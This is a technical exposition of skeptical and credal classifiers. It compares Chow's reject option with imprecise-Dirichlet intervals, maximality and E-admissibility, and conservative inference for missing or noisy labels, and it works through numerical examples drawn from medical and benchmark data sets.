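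Mao's theorems assume that the training sample comes from the same distribution on which the classifier will be judged, so they take clean labels for granted. If the labels are noisy, the theorems still hold, but they describe a classifier that predicts the recorded labels well and abstains when those labels, rather than the true ones, are too uncertain. With 20% of the labels reversed and c = 0.1, a training method with perfect guarantees would produce a classifier that abstains on every case.

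The theorems still apply when labels are reversed at a known rate. The corrected cost c′ is below one half whenever c and q are, so it is a valid cost of abstaining. Training on the noisy labels with c′ in place of c leads, in the limit, to Chow's rule for the true labels. No single cost does this for redrawn or omitted labels. Mao mentions an early response to the problem, a rule with several thresholds that Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed in 2000 for cases where the estimated probabilities contain errors. Like c′, these thresholds depend on how well the user knows those errors.

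## How does a skeptical classifier decide which labels to leave open?

A skeptical classifier takes into account how many records a probability is based on, which Chow's rule does not. It needs one method for turning records into probability intervals and another for turning those intervals into predictions.

### From counts to an interval

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, illustrates the first step with a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws six marbles, one of them red, and wants the probability that the next one is red. The observed share is 1/6, but six draws are weak evidence about the bag. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like s imaginary earlier draws, a share t of them red. After n real draws, n₁ of them red, the probability that the next one is red is (n₁ + st)/(n + s).

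Nobody knows the right s and t for a bag they have never opened, and different choices give different probabilities. Nguyen, in *Uncertainty reasoning and machine learning*, compares standard priors on a coin that landed tails on both tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0 under one prior, 0.17 under another and 0.25 under a third. The probability can also depend on how we list the outcomes. The third prior adds one imaginary marble of each colour, so red gets a probability of 2/9 if the colours are red, blue and green, but 2/8 if they are red and not red.

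Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and uses every t between 0 and 1 at once. Bayes' rule updates each prior separately, and the resulting probabilities fill the interval

[n₁/(n + s), (n₁ + s)/(n + s)].

The lower end of the interval is the case where none of the s imaginary draws were red, and the upper end is the case where all of them were. With s = 2, the probability of a red marble lies between 0.125 and 0.375, however we group the other colours. Before the first draw, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After 100 red marbles and 100 others, it runs from 0.495 to 0.505. A single symmetric prior gives 0.5 both before the first draw and after these 200. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists this among the faults of the standard Bayesian approach.

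The width of the interval is s/(n + s), so a larger s makes the interval narrow more slowly as data accumulate. As s approaches 0, the interval shrinks to the observed share, and one red marble in one draw is enough to conclude that every marble is red. As s grows without limit, the interval stays close to the full range from 0 to 1 whatever the data. Bernard calls the first extreme too precise and the second too imprecise. Moderate values of s also give different results. For the coin with two tails in two tosses, the upper probability of heads is 0.33 with s = 1 and 0.50 with s = 2.

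### The naive credal classifier

Patients have many features, so few past patients will match a new one on all of them, and a classifier cannot rely on counting similar cases. The naive Bayes classifier avoids this problem by assuming that features are independent of each other among patients with the same label. It multiplies the share of patients who have the label by the frequency of each of the new patient's features among them. It does the same for patients without the label, then rescales the two products to sum to 1.

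Zaffalon extended this classifier to credal sets in 1999. In the version that Carranza Alarcón and Destercke use, each label is a separate yes-or-no problem, and the imprecise Dirichlet model gives an interval for every feature frequency. They estimate the share of patients with the label as a single number, on the grounds that there are usually enough records for that. The lower probability of the label is A/(A + B), where

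A = P(label) × the product of the lowest feature frequencies among patients with the label,

B = P(no label) × the product of the highest feature frequencies among patients without it.

The upper probability swaps lowest and highest.

Suppose the records cover 50 patients with diabetes and 50 without. Of those with diabetes, 40 have high blood sugar and 30 are over 65. Of those without, 10 have high blood sugar and 20 are over 65. For a patient over 65 with high blood sugar, naive Bayes gives a probability of diabetes of 0.86. With s = 2, the naive credal classifier gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.87. With only five patients in each group and the same proportions, naive Bayes would still give 0.86, but the interval would run from 0.50 to 0.94.

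Features widen the interval even when they carry no information. Suppose three in five patients in both groups are overweight, and so is the new patient. Naive Bayes still gives 0.86, but the interval from the small sample widens to between 0.38 and 0.96 because each frequency adds imprecision to the product. The same value of s can therefore make a classifier much more cautious on a dataset with hundreds of features than on one with a dozen.

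The intervals also protect against zero counts. If none of the five patients with diabetes smoked, naive Bayes gives every smoker a zero probability of diabetes, regardless of the other evidence. The naive credal classifier allows the frequency of smoking among patients with diabetes to be as high as 2/7, so the upper probability of diabetes stays above zero. The method needs features with a few distinct values, so Carranza Alarcón and Destercke divide continuous features into five or six ranges of equal width.

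Other classifiers build their intervals differently, and not all of those intervals depend on the amount of data. Imprecise Gaussian discriminant analysis lets the average of each feature within a group vary by τ/n on either side of the observed average, where n is the size of the group and τ has the same role as s. That range shrinks as records accumulate. An ε-contamination model replaces a fixed share ε of an estimated distribution with an arbitrary one. With ε = 0.1, an estimate of 0.8 becomes the interval from 0.72 to 0.82, whether it comes from ten records or ten million. For deep networks, *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) keeps the Dirichlet update but uses several models to produce the virtual counts, whose total can vary from case to case.

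### Maximality and E-admissibility

A set of distributions may have no single best answer, because the best answer can differ between distributions. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke consider two ways to extend the rule of choosing the answer with the smallest expected loss to a set of distributions, and both can return several answers.

Under maximality, one answer dominates another if it has the smaller expected loss under every distribution in the credal set. The classifier returns every answer that no other answer dominates. Under E-admissibility, it returns every answer that has the smallest expected loss under at least one distribution in that set.

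For a task with one label per case and the zero-one loss, one answer dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution the classifier considers. Suppose that of ten similar past patients, five had pneumonia, four had a stroke and one had a fracture, and s = 2. If the two imaginary patients both had strokes, strokes would lead six to five, so pneumonia does not dominate stroke. Fractures could reach at most three, so pneumonia dominates fracture. The classifier returns pneumonia and stroke. Corani and Zaffalon (2008) describe the naive credal classifier as returning every class that no other class dominates.

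The two rules can disagree. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke give an example with two labels, the zero-one loss and four distributions:

| Answer | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0,1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1,0) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (1,1) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The most probable answer is (0,0) under P₁ and P₂, (1,1) under P₃ and (1,0) under P₄, so E-admissibility returns these three. Maximality also keeps (0,1). No single distribution makes (0,1) more probable than all three of its rivals, but each rival is less probable than (0,1) under at least one distribution: (0,0) under P₄, and both (1,0) and (1,1) under P₁.

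A credal set is convex, so it contains every mixture of the four distributions. An equal mixture of P₁ and P₄ gives each answer a probability of 0.25, so (0,1) ties for best, but no mixture puts it strictly ahead. Over the full convex set, E-admissibility therefore returns four answers if ties count and three if they don't.

Every E-admissible answer is also maximal, so maximality is the more cautious rule. It is also usually easier to compute. The difference between two answers' expected losses is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the credal set, and here checking the four distributions in the table is enough. Testing whether an answer is E-admissible means searching the whole set for a single distribution under which that answer has the lowest expected loss.

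If the true distribution lies in the credal set, both rules return a set that contains the best prediction. If it lies outside, this guarantee weakens. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* quantifies the weakening for its own prediction regions, which have at least a required probability under every distribution in the credal set. If the true distribution is at a total variation distance of δ from the credal set, a region's probability can fall below the required level by up to δ.

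A simpler rule, interval dominance, eliminates an answer only if its lowest possible expected loss is higher than another answer's highest. This can leave too many labels open. Suppose the first of two labels has a probability between 0.6 and 1, and the second between 0 and 1. Under the Hamming loss, (1,1) has between 0 and 1.4 expected errors and (0,1) has between 0.6 and 2. These ranges overlap, and interval dominance keeps all four answers. But (1,1) and (0,1) agree on the second label, so that label adds the same amount to both losses, whatever its probability. Maximality compares the losses under one distribution at a time, so this amount cancels, and maximality returns (1,*).

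Some methods that use sets of probabilities are not skeptical. The Γ-minimax rule, common in distributionally robust learning, picks the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. Except for ties, it gives a single answer however wide the probability intervals are.

### The exact test for the Hamming loss

Comparing every ordered pair of the 2^m possible vectors takes 2^m(2^m − 1) tests. Hamming loss allows a shortcut, because the difference in expected loss between two vectors depends only on the labels where they disagree.

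Suppose two vectors disagree on k labels. On each of these, the first vector predicts some value aᵢ and the second predicts the opposite. The second vector's expected number of errors minus the first's is the sum, over the k labels, of 2P(aᵢ) − 1. The first vector therefore dominates the second exactly when

the smallest value of ΣP(aᵢ) over the credal set is greater than k/2.

A single label meets the condition when the lower probability of its predicted value exceeds one half. Two labels meet it when the probabilities of their predicted values add up to more than 1 under every distribution.

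The condition involves only the labels on which the two vectors differ, so one test covers many comparisons. If (1,0) beats (0,1) on the first two of ten labels, the test eliminates every vector that starts with (0,1), whatever its other eight values. The algorithm of Carranza Alarcón and Destercke tests every assignment of values to every non-empty group of labels. A group of k labels has 2^k assignments, so m labels require 3^m − 1 tests in total.

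| Labels | Tests in the exact algorithm | Tests in plain enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 1,047,552 |
| 23 | about 94 billion | about 70 trillion |

The amount of computation grows as the number of vectors to the power of 1.58, although the paper describes it as almost linear. Each test is also a small optimization problem. For a probability tree, in which the interval for each label depends on the values of the labels before it, a classifier can solve this problem by working backwards from the leaves and choosing the less favourable end of each interval. Discarding vectors as soon as they are dominated saves time, but not in the worst case. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke could not find a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of labels, and they suspect there may be none.

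### Why separate intervals can leave too much open

A quicker method handles each label separately. It predicts 1 if the label's whole interval is above one half, predicts 0 if the whole interval is below, and leaves the label open if the interval contains one half, even as an endpoint. The resulting partial vector covers every answer that the exact method would return, but it may cover others too.

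Carranza Alarcón and Destercke give an example with a probability tree for two labels. The probability that the first label is 1 lies between 0.456 and 0.556, and the probability that the second is 1 lies between 0.354 and 0.502. Both intervals contain one half, so the quick method leaves both labels open and returns (*,*). The exact method removes (0,1) because (1,0) dominates it. This dominance requires the probability that the first label is 1 and the probability that the second is 0 to add up to more than 1 under every distribution in the set. The smallest sum under any one distribution is 1.001. Adding the two lower probabilities, 0.456 and 0.498, gives only 0.954, which is too low because no single distribution in the set reaches both minimums. The exact method therefore returns {(0,0),(1,0),(1,1)}, which no partial vector can express.

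The condition means that (1,0) dominates (0,1) when the first label is more probable than the second under every distribution. For example, the first label might be diabetes and the second kidney disease caused by diabetes, which nobody can have without diabetes. The exact method then removes the impossible answer (0,1), even if both intervals contain one half. It does so as long as every distribution gives some probability to diabetes without kidney disease.

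With one precise distribution, the marginal probability of each label is enough to minimise the Hamming loss, so the difficulty comes from using a set of distributions. The same difficulty arises in ranking, where *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) finds that marginal probabilities are not enough under maximality, except for special credal sets.

The exact method can keep impossible answers. In the earlier example, the patient has exactly one of type 1 and type 2 diabetes. If the probability of type 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, maximality under the zero-one loss returns only the two possible answers, (1,0) and (0,1). Under the Hamming loss, it returns all four vectors. Predicting both types is a hedge that always produces exactly one error, while predicting type 1 alone produces between 0.8 and 1.2 expected errors, so neither dominates the other.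 A user who finds the answer (1,1) absurd needs a different loss.

### When the classifier models labels independently

The quick method is exact if the classifier treats the labels as independent given the features and gives each label its own interval. This is the set-valued version of binary relevance, the standard approach of training a separate classifier for each label.

The E-admissible answers form a partial vector with a star for each undecided label. Suppose the intervals for the first two labels contain one half. Because the labels are independent, the classifier can choose a probability from each interval without affecting the other. Some distribution therefore makes (0,0) the best answer on those labels, another makes (0,1) the best, and so on, so all four combinations are E-admissible. On a label whose interval lies entirely above one half, 1 is the best answer under every distribution.

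Maximality gives the same set. Any vector outside it differs from the decided value of at least one label. Changing those labels to their decided values gives a vector that dominates the original, because each decided value has a lower probability above one half, so these lower probabilities sum to more than half the number of changed labels. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke show that this also holds for the zero-one loss, since the most probable vector of independent labels takes the more probable value of each one.

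If the conditions are assumed to be independent, a classifier for 23 conditions needs two bounds per condition instead of 94 billion tests. However, a classifier that models diabetes and its kidney complication separately cannot rule out the complication without the disease. The partial vector is exact for the model, but the model leaves out this relation, which is well known to doctors.

When labels are dependent, the quick method is only an approximation. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke tested it on random probability trees. They drew each branch probability at random between 0 and 1, widened it by ε on both sides, and compared the quick method with the exact one on samples of 2,000 trees, with five repetitions. The table shows how often the two returned the same set.

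| ε | 2 labels | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 73.6% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.25 | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.35 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The quick method can go wrong only if at least two labels are undecided, which becomes more likely as labels are added. With very wide intervals, nearly every label is undecided under both methods, so they agree again. With two labels, the quick method is worst at moderate imprecision. The paper draws this conclusion in general, but with five or more labels the method was inexact most often with the narrowest intervals. Most errors were small. With 11 labels and ε = 0.05, the quick method added up to a quarter of all possible vectors in 25% of the trees, and more than a quarter in 1.4%. In every setting, it added more than half of the possible vectors in about 1% of the trees or fewer. Real labels do not follow random trees, so these rates are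 only a rough guide, but they suggest that the quick method is safe for a handful of labels and doubtful for hundreds.

### The two rules on the same counts

The simplest comparison between a skeptical rule and a reject option uses one label and a group of similar patients. Suppose the reject option uses the observed share of positives as the probability that the label is positive and abstains when that share is between 0.35 and 0.65, which is Chow's rule with an abstention loss of 0.35. The skeptical rule uses the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2.

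| Positive records | Observed share | Reject option | Interval | Skeptical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | predicts 1 | 0.50 to 1.00 | abstains |
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | abstains | 0.50 to 0.67 | abstains |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | predicts 1 | 0.58 to 0.75 | predicts 1 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | abstains | 0.59 to 0.61 | predicts 1 |

The reject option treats 6 of 10 and 60 of 100 alike because the share is the same. The skeptical rule commits at 60 of 100 because no prior it considers would lower the probability to one half. At 2 of 2, the reject option is completely confident, but the skeptical rule abstains.

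Smoothing the reject option's probability estimate does not help much. With a prior that adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative, two positives out of two give a probability of 0.75, and even one positive record gives 0.67. Both lie outside the band, so the reject option would predict 1 from a single patient's record.

The reject option leaves a label open because the estimate is close to the boundary, and the skeptical rule does so because data are lacking. Hüllermeier and Waegeman relate this distinction to an older one between conflict, where the evidence supports more than one class, and ignorance, where there is little evidence for any class. They also describe how to measure the two in a credal set. Total uncertainty is the largest entropy of any distribution in the set, and the ignorance part is a generalized Hartley measure, which for a yes-or-no label is the width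 of the interval in bits. When 2 of 2 examples have the label, the total is 1 bit, half of it ignorance. When 60 of 100 do, the total is almost the same, 0.98 bits, but only 0.02 bits are ignorance.

The lower bound n₁/(n + s) exceeds one half exactly when the positives outnumber the negatives by more than s, so the skeptical rule can be applied by comparing counts. With s = 2, the rule commits once one label leads by three records. With 2 positives out of 2 records, or 6 out of 10, the lead is two and the lower bound is exactly one half, so the rule leaves the label open. With s = 1, it would commit in both cases.

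When there are many records, one label can easily lead by three through chance alone. Suppose exactly half of a large group of patients have a condition. In a random sample of 100 patients from this group, chance produces a lead of more than two about 76% of the time, and each time the skeptical rule commits to an answer that is no better than a coin flip. The reject option would almost always abstain. The skeptical rule commits so often because its interval covers doubt about the prior, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but leaves out sampling error, which shrinks only as 1/√n. At 100 records the interval is 0.02 wide, while the standard error of the share is 0.05.

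The imprecise Dirichlet model can correct this because, as Bernard shows, it gives lower and upper probabilities for statements about the true share as well as for the next observation. A classifier could be set to commit only if the lower probability that the true share exceeds one half is at least 0.95. At 60 of 100, that lower probability is about 0.96, so the classifier would predict 1. At 53 of 100, it is about 0.65, so the classifier would abstain, although the ordinary skeptical rule would commit.

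### Should a classifier commit at 0.51?

A skeptical rule can still make many errors after more records have reduced sampling error. With 5,100 positives in 10,000 records, the interval runs from 0.5099 to 0.5101, so the rule predicts 1 and will be wrong for about 49% of such patients. If a referral does much less harm than a misdiagnosis, a reject option would be better because it would refer these patients.

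The skeptical rule behaves this way because it compares only the answers 0 and 1, and 1 is the better answer if its probability is 0.51. The rule withholds a prediction only when it cannot rank the two answers. With enough data it can always rank them, unless the true probability is exactly one half.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke regard this as a strength. They argue that abstentions should become rarer as knowledge increases, and they criticise the reject option and partial abstention because their penalties ignore the number of records, N. They suggest a penalty that depends on N and vanishes as N grows, but this would have the opposite effect, because a classifier with no penalty for abstaining would leave every label open. For abstentions to disappear, the penalty would have to rise to at least one half per label. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke also do not settle whether a classifier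 should still abstain once it has all the information. Under Chow's rule, it should whenever the penalty for abstaining is below one half and the outcome is random enough.

The two approaches can be combined by treating abstention as a third answer with a fixed loss c and applying maximality to all three answers. Predicting 1 dominates abstaining when the lower probability of label 1 is above 1 − c, and abstaining dominates predicting 1 when the upper probability is below 1 − c. Similarly, predicting 0 dominates abstaining when the upper probability of label 1 is below c, and abstaining dominates predicting 0 when the lower probability is above c. The classifier therefore compares the whole probability interval with Chow's thresholds, c and 1 − c, whereas the ordinary skeptical rule compares it with one half.

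With c = 0.35 and s = 2, the counts now lead to different results:

| Positive records | Interval | Answers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.50 to 1.00 | predict 1, or abstain |
| 7 of 10 | 0.58 to 0.75 | predict 1, or abstain |
| 60 of 100 | 0.59 to 0.61 | abstain |
| 70 of 100 | 0.69 to 0.71 | predict 1 |
| 5,100 of 10,000 | 0.5099 to 0.5101 | abstain |

The combined rule separates two reasons for withholding a prediction. At 60 of 100 and at 5,100 of 10,000, abstaining is the best answer under every distribution in the set, so more records of the same kind are unlikely to change it and the patient needs a test. At 2 of 2 and 7 of 10, the interval contains the threshold of 0.65, and a few more records might justify a prediction. A hospital that wants a single decision in these cases can withhold the prediction until the interval no longer contains the threshold.

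The extra caution means the classifier needs more records before it predicts a label, especially when the penalty c for abstaining is low. If every record in a group is positive, the classifier needs at least four records to predict 1 with c = 0.35, nine with c = 0.2 and nineteen with c = 0.1. Groups defined by rare combinations of features may never have that many records.

The combined rule still treats every recorded label as correct. In a group where 60% of people have diabetes, the errors in the Madrid diabetes code reduce the recorded share to about 48%. With 10,000 records, the interval from the imprecise Dirichlet model is about 0.0002 wide and lies entirely below one half, so the ordinary skeptical rule would predict "no diabetes" for the whole group.

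## Can doubt about the labels themselves be carried into the prediction?

The skeptical rule fails on the Madrid codes because the interval from the imprecise Dirichlet model narrows as records accumulate, whether or not the records are correct. A credal set can represent doubt about the labels only if the user adds that doubt, as a range of possible error rates or of possible true labels. A wider set leads to fewer predictions, and it is hard to widen the set no more than the doubt justifies.

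### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with the same features have a condition. If noise redraws 80% of the labels, each positive with probability β = 0.2, about 340 of the records will be positive. With s = 2, the interval runs from 0.339 to 0.341, so the skeptical rule predicts that all these patients are healthy and is wrong for 900 of them.

Now suppose the user knows β but knows only that q, the share of redrawn labels, lies between 0 and 0.8. The true share of ill patients is (0.34 − 0.2q)/(1 − q), which rises from 0.34 at q = 0 to 0.90 at q = 0.8. The credal set covers that range, which contains one half, so the rule does not choose between the two labels. Doubt about the prior widens the range by less than 0.01 at either end.

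This protection fails if the bound on q is too low. The true share crosses one half at q = 0.53. If a user were sure that noise had redrawn at most half of the labels, the interval would run from 0.34 to 0.48, and the rule would again predict the wrong answer.

Other patients can help set the bound if the same noise affects everyone. With β = 0.2, the recorded share in a group cannot exceed 1 − 0.8q. If another group has 95% positive records, q is at most about 0.06, and the true share in the first group is at most 0.35. However, if the highest recorded share in any group is low, that does not prove the noise is heavy.

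For hospital codes, the omission rate is usually unknown. Suppose an auditor knows only that a hospital omits between 15% and 30% of its diabetes codes and wrongly adds a code to 1.5% of patients without diabetes. In a group where 40% have the code, the true share with diabetes lies between 0.46 and 0.56. Because this range includes 0.5, the skeptical rule leaves the diagnosis undecided. Using only the 20.7% omission rate from Madrid would give a share of 0.495 and a prediction of no diabetes.

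### Filling the gaps in every possible way

When labels are missing, the user may have no error rate to bound and may not know why the labels are missing. An example in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, shows how much can depend on the reason. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it is always correct, but one patient's result is missing. The base rate gives her a 99% chance of being healthy, which is correct only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. If the laboratory loses only negative results, she is certainly healthy, and if it loses only positive ones, she is certainly ill. Someone who knows nothing about why the result is missing can only say that the probability is between 0 and 1.

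Assuming nothing about how labels go missing is also an extreme position. "Healthy" remains the more probable answer unless positive results go missing more than 99 times as often as negative ones. If a user can rule out any difference greater than tenfold, the probability of "healthy" lies between 0.91 and 0.999, which is enough to predict "healthy".

Zaffalon (2005), in *Conservative Rules for Predictive Inference with Incomplete Data*, extended this reasoning to learning from data with the conservative inference rule. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, generalized it. The user divides the data into a part where values are missing at random and a part where they are missing for unknown reasons. The rule ignores the random gaps, as ordinary methods do. It fills the other gaps in every possible way, calculates the probability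 of interest for each completed data set under every prior in the credal set, and keeps the lowest and highest results. Zaffalon and Miranda's version for classification puts the training labels in the second part, so the rule covers labels that are missing for unknown reasons.

Suppose ten similar patients have four positive labels, two negative ones and four missing ones. Ignoring the missing labels gives a positive share of 4/6, or 0.67. The share would be 0.4 if all four missing labels were negative and 0.8 if all were positive. The rule uses the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 (0.33 to 0.83 with the imaginary draws for s = 2) and does not choose a label.

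With a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, a skeptical classifier that ignored the missing labels would have an interval from 0.664 to 0.668 and predict 1. The conservative rule would still have an interval from 0.40 to 0.80.

The conservative rule predicts 1 only when the positive records outnumber the negative and missing ones together by more than s. In a large sample, this fixes how one-sided the recorded labels have to be:

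| Share of labels missing | Share of recorded labels that must agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | over 50% |
| 10% | over 56% |
| 20% | over 63% |
| 40% | over 83% |
| 50% or more | no share is enough |

With half the labels missing, the rule leaves the label open even if every recorded label is positive. It is this cautious because it assumes nothing about the missing labels, and any knowledge about them makes it less so. For example, if a disk failure erased two of the four missing labels in the group of ten, the rule can drop those two, and the interval shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.75.

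Wrongly treating a missing entry as random can produce an interval that excludes the estimate from the complete data, as a small example in Zaffalon and Miranda's paper shows. They estimate the chance of tuberculosis among recent visitors to Asia from six records, which give 0.375 when complete. They then erase two travel entries and one tuberculosis entry, and treat the travel entries as missing for unknown reasons and the tuberculosis entry as missing at random. This gives an interval from 0.50 to 0.87, while treating all three entries as missing at random gives a single estimate of 0.86. The interval excludes 0.375 because the erased tuberculosis entry was a "no". If they had treated that entry as missing for unknown reasons too, the lower end would have been 0.375.

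We generally cannot tell from the records which gaps are random. Zaffalon argues that in medicine many are not. Doctors and patients talk more about present symptoms than absent ones, and doctors order the tests that fit their suspicions, so the missing tests are evidence about the diagnosis. Another hospital with different habits and a different budget will leave different gaps. The rule does need one assumption, that the gaps in the new patient's features depend on her true label only through the features themselves. Without it, the interval would always run from 0 to 1.

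Zaffalon also assumes that records may be incomplete but never false. An omitted diabetes code leaves no visible gap, so the record counts as false. Using discharge codes therefore requires a bound on how often diabetes codes are omitted. Every absent code could instead be treated as a missing label, since the codes that are present are nearly always right, but the upper probability of diabetes would then be 1 in every group, and the classifier could never predict that a patient does not have it.

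### The naive credal classifier 2

*Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008) builds the conservative rule into the naive credal classifier, producing the naive credal classifier 2. The user declares which features have random gaps, and can declare different ones for the training records and the new case. To test whether one class dominates another, the classifier fills each gap not declared random in the way that most favours the second class. It treats every such missing value as different from the new patient's value in training records of the first class, and as matching it in records of the second. If the patient's own value is missing, it tries all the possible ones. An exact algorithm avoids listing every combination, so the time to classify a case grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

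This treatment affects weak features most. Suppose that, among patients whose weight is recorded, 60% of the ill and 50% of the healthy are overweight, so being overweight favours illness by a factor of 1.2. If 10% of the weights in each group are missing, the true share may be as low as 0.54 among ill patients and as high as 0.55 among healthy ones, so being overweight can count slightly against illness. In a data set with dozens of weak features, these worst-case factors multiply.

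The classifier assumes that every training record has an observed class and that only features can be missing. The experiments therefore test the conservative approach on missing features but not on missing labels. Missing labels could be harder to handle, because a record without a label gives uncertain evidence about every feature frequency.

Corani and Zaffalon took 18 complete data sets from a public repository, used half of each for training and deleted some feature values. In one set of experiments, each value had a 5% chance of deletion. They ran two versions of the classifier, one treating all missing values as random and the other treating them all as unexplained. For each version, they measured the accuracy of an ordinary naive Bayes classifier on the cases where that version gave a single answer and on the rest. Naive Bayes was 80.5% accurate overall.

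| | Gaps treated as random | Gaps treated as unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a single answer | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on those cases | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on the other cases | 48.4% | 74.2% |
| Sets of several classes that contained the true one | 84.0% | 97.9% |
| Average number of classes in those sets | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The last two rows cover only the data sets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 classes on average. Corani and Zaffalon then deleted values selectively, from one half of each feature's range in the training data and from the other half in the test data. The pattern was the same, with drops from 83.5% to 48.0% and from 90.4% to 71.3%. Naive Bayes did worse on the undecided cases in every data set under both kinds of deletion.

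The version that assumes data are missing at random withheld a single answer in few cases, and naive Bayes was wrong on about half of them, so the caution seems justified. The other version is harder to defend on these figures, because it withheld a single answer in two thirds of cases and naive Bayes got three quarters of those right.

A reject option would often not have found the same doubtful cases as the credal classifier. About 62% of all cases had a naive Bayes probability above 90%, and a reject option with any ordinary threshold would accept them. The version of the credal classifier that treats gaps as random left 1.5% of these cases open. Naive Bayes was right on only 54% of those, compared with 94% of the rest. On a heart-imaging data set with 67 training cases, the credal classifier left open every case with a naive Bayes probability below 75%, and naive Bayes did no better than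 guessing on these cases. On a larger data set of emails, with 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier gave a single answer for about 40% of the cases with a probability between 50% and 55%. The credal classifier therefore does more than apply a stricter threshold. But Corani and Zaffalon did not compare it with a reject option that answered the same share of cases.

### When the caution is justified, and when it is not

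The strongest case for making no assumptions about why values are missing comes from an experiment in which Corani and Zaffalon deleted values in a way meant to mislead the classifier. The task was to predict the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from three of their votes. In the training data, they hid two of the three votes for members of one party who shared a common voting pattern. In the test data, they did the same for members of the other party who shared a different common pattern. Each deletion affected about 26% of the records.

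Naive Bayes was right on 71.4% of the test cases. The version that makes no assumption about why data are missing gave a single answer for 55.3% of the cases and was right on 99.2% of those. On the remaining cases, naive Bayes did worse than a coin flip, with 37.1% accuracy.

Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to check the classifier, had estimated the accuracy of naive Bayes at 88.2%. A hospital that tested its classifier in this usual way would have had no warning, because the held-out records had the same gaps as the rest of the training data. The example is extreme and depends on the cause of the gaps changing between training and use, but that cause changes whenever a classifier moves from the hospital that trained it to another.

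Corani and Zaffalon acknowledge that the classifier can also be too cautious. When they tripled the deletion rate from 5% to 15%, the share of cases with a single answer fell from 54.8% to 18.3% on one data set and from 54.3% to 1.2% on another. Naive Bayes lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on each. Removing redundant features raised the share of single answers on the second data set to 10.2%, and treating the missing values in half of the remaining features as randomly missing raised it to 58.5%.

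The classifier showed a different weakness on a data set of eucalyptus trees. Each class had at least one level of tree vigour that never occurred among its training records. If a new tree's vigour was missing, the classifier could fill in the level that ruled out whichever class was ahead, so no class ever dominated another and it returned all five. This happened for 35 trees that the other version had classified correctly. When Corani and Zaffalon specified that each missing vigour was one of five of the seven levels, the classifier got 32 of the 35 right and gave a single answer for each. Such partial knowledge is often available. For example, a doctor who skips a second test because the first was negative usually knows roughly what the second would have shown.

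### Training on plausible corrections

We can account for doubt about which labels are wrong by training models on many plausible corrections of the data. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from a model of the noise, such as the share of ill patients whom the records show as healthy. They use it to calculate the probability that each training label is wrong. They then draw a random set of corrections with these probabilities, discarding any draw in which the share of labels changed is more than 10% above or below the expected share, and train a model on the corrected data. They repeat this many times. For a new case, the share of these models that disagree with the main model's prediction indicates how much that prediction depends on which labels were wrong.

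Their argument for doing this starts from a measure they call regret. A prediction for a training case is regretful if it matches exactly one of the recorded label and the true label. With two classes, this happens exactly when the recorded label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. The expected regret for a case therefore equals the probability that its label is wrong, and better training cannot lower it. The user can lower it only by withholding predictions or removing noise from the data.

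Nagaraj and colleagues tested this on five clinical data sets. In one, used to predict mortality in 20,334 patients, they flipped 40% of the positive labels to negative and trained a logistic regression. A standard correction to the loss reduced the true error on the training data from 33.2% to 19.4%. Regret stayed at 19.5%, but the share of wrong predictions that looked right fell from 17.3% to 5.8%, while more correct predictions looked wrong.

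Regret measures whether a user can tell which predictions are right, not how many are right. Corrected training may therefore still be useful despite this result, but a hospital with a good average error rate still cannot tell which patients have the wrong prediction. Even when only 5% of positive patients were mislabeled as negative, more than half of the patients in each data set had a negative label that might be wrong.

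In one experiment, a model used 992 laboratory tests of whether a stretch of DNA regulates a gene to choose which future tests were worth running. At a 20% abstention rate, the share of successful tests was 10.7% higher when the model abstained based on the disagreement score rather than its own predicted probability. The noise model is questionable because it uses each experiment's p-value as the chance that an ineffective stretch would count as a success. That chance is the significance threshold, which is the same for every experiment.

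In a second experiment, on 15,254 patients, Nagaraj and colleagues used a related score called ambiguity, which measures how often the plausible models' predictions differ from the plausible labels. With 20% label noise, using ambiguity to choose which 40% of patients to abstain on gave an error 6.6% lower than using predicted probability. But computing ambiguity for a new case requires a label for that case, even if only a cheap and noisy one, and the predicted probability was computed without that label.

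The method needs a correct noise model in which each label is more likely to be right than wrong. If the assumed rate is wrong, the plausible models may all give the same wrong prediction. The paper suggests assuming a higher rate or accepting a wider range of draws. A user could also repeat the procedure for several rates and predict only when the answer stays the same, which would be closer to skeptical inference.

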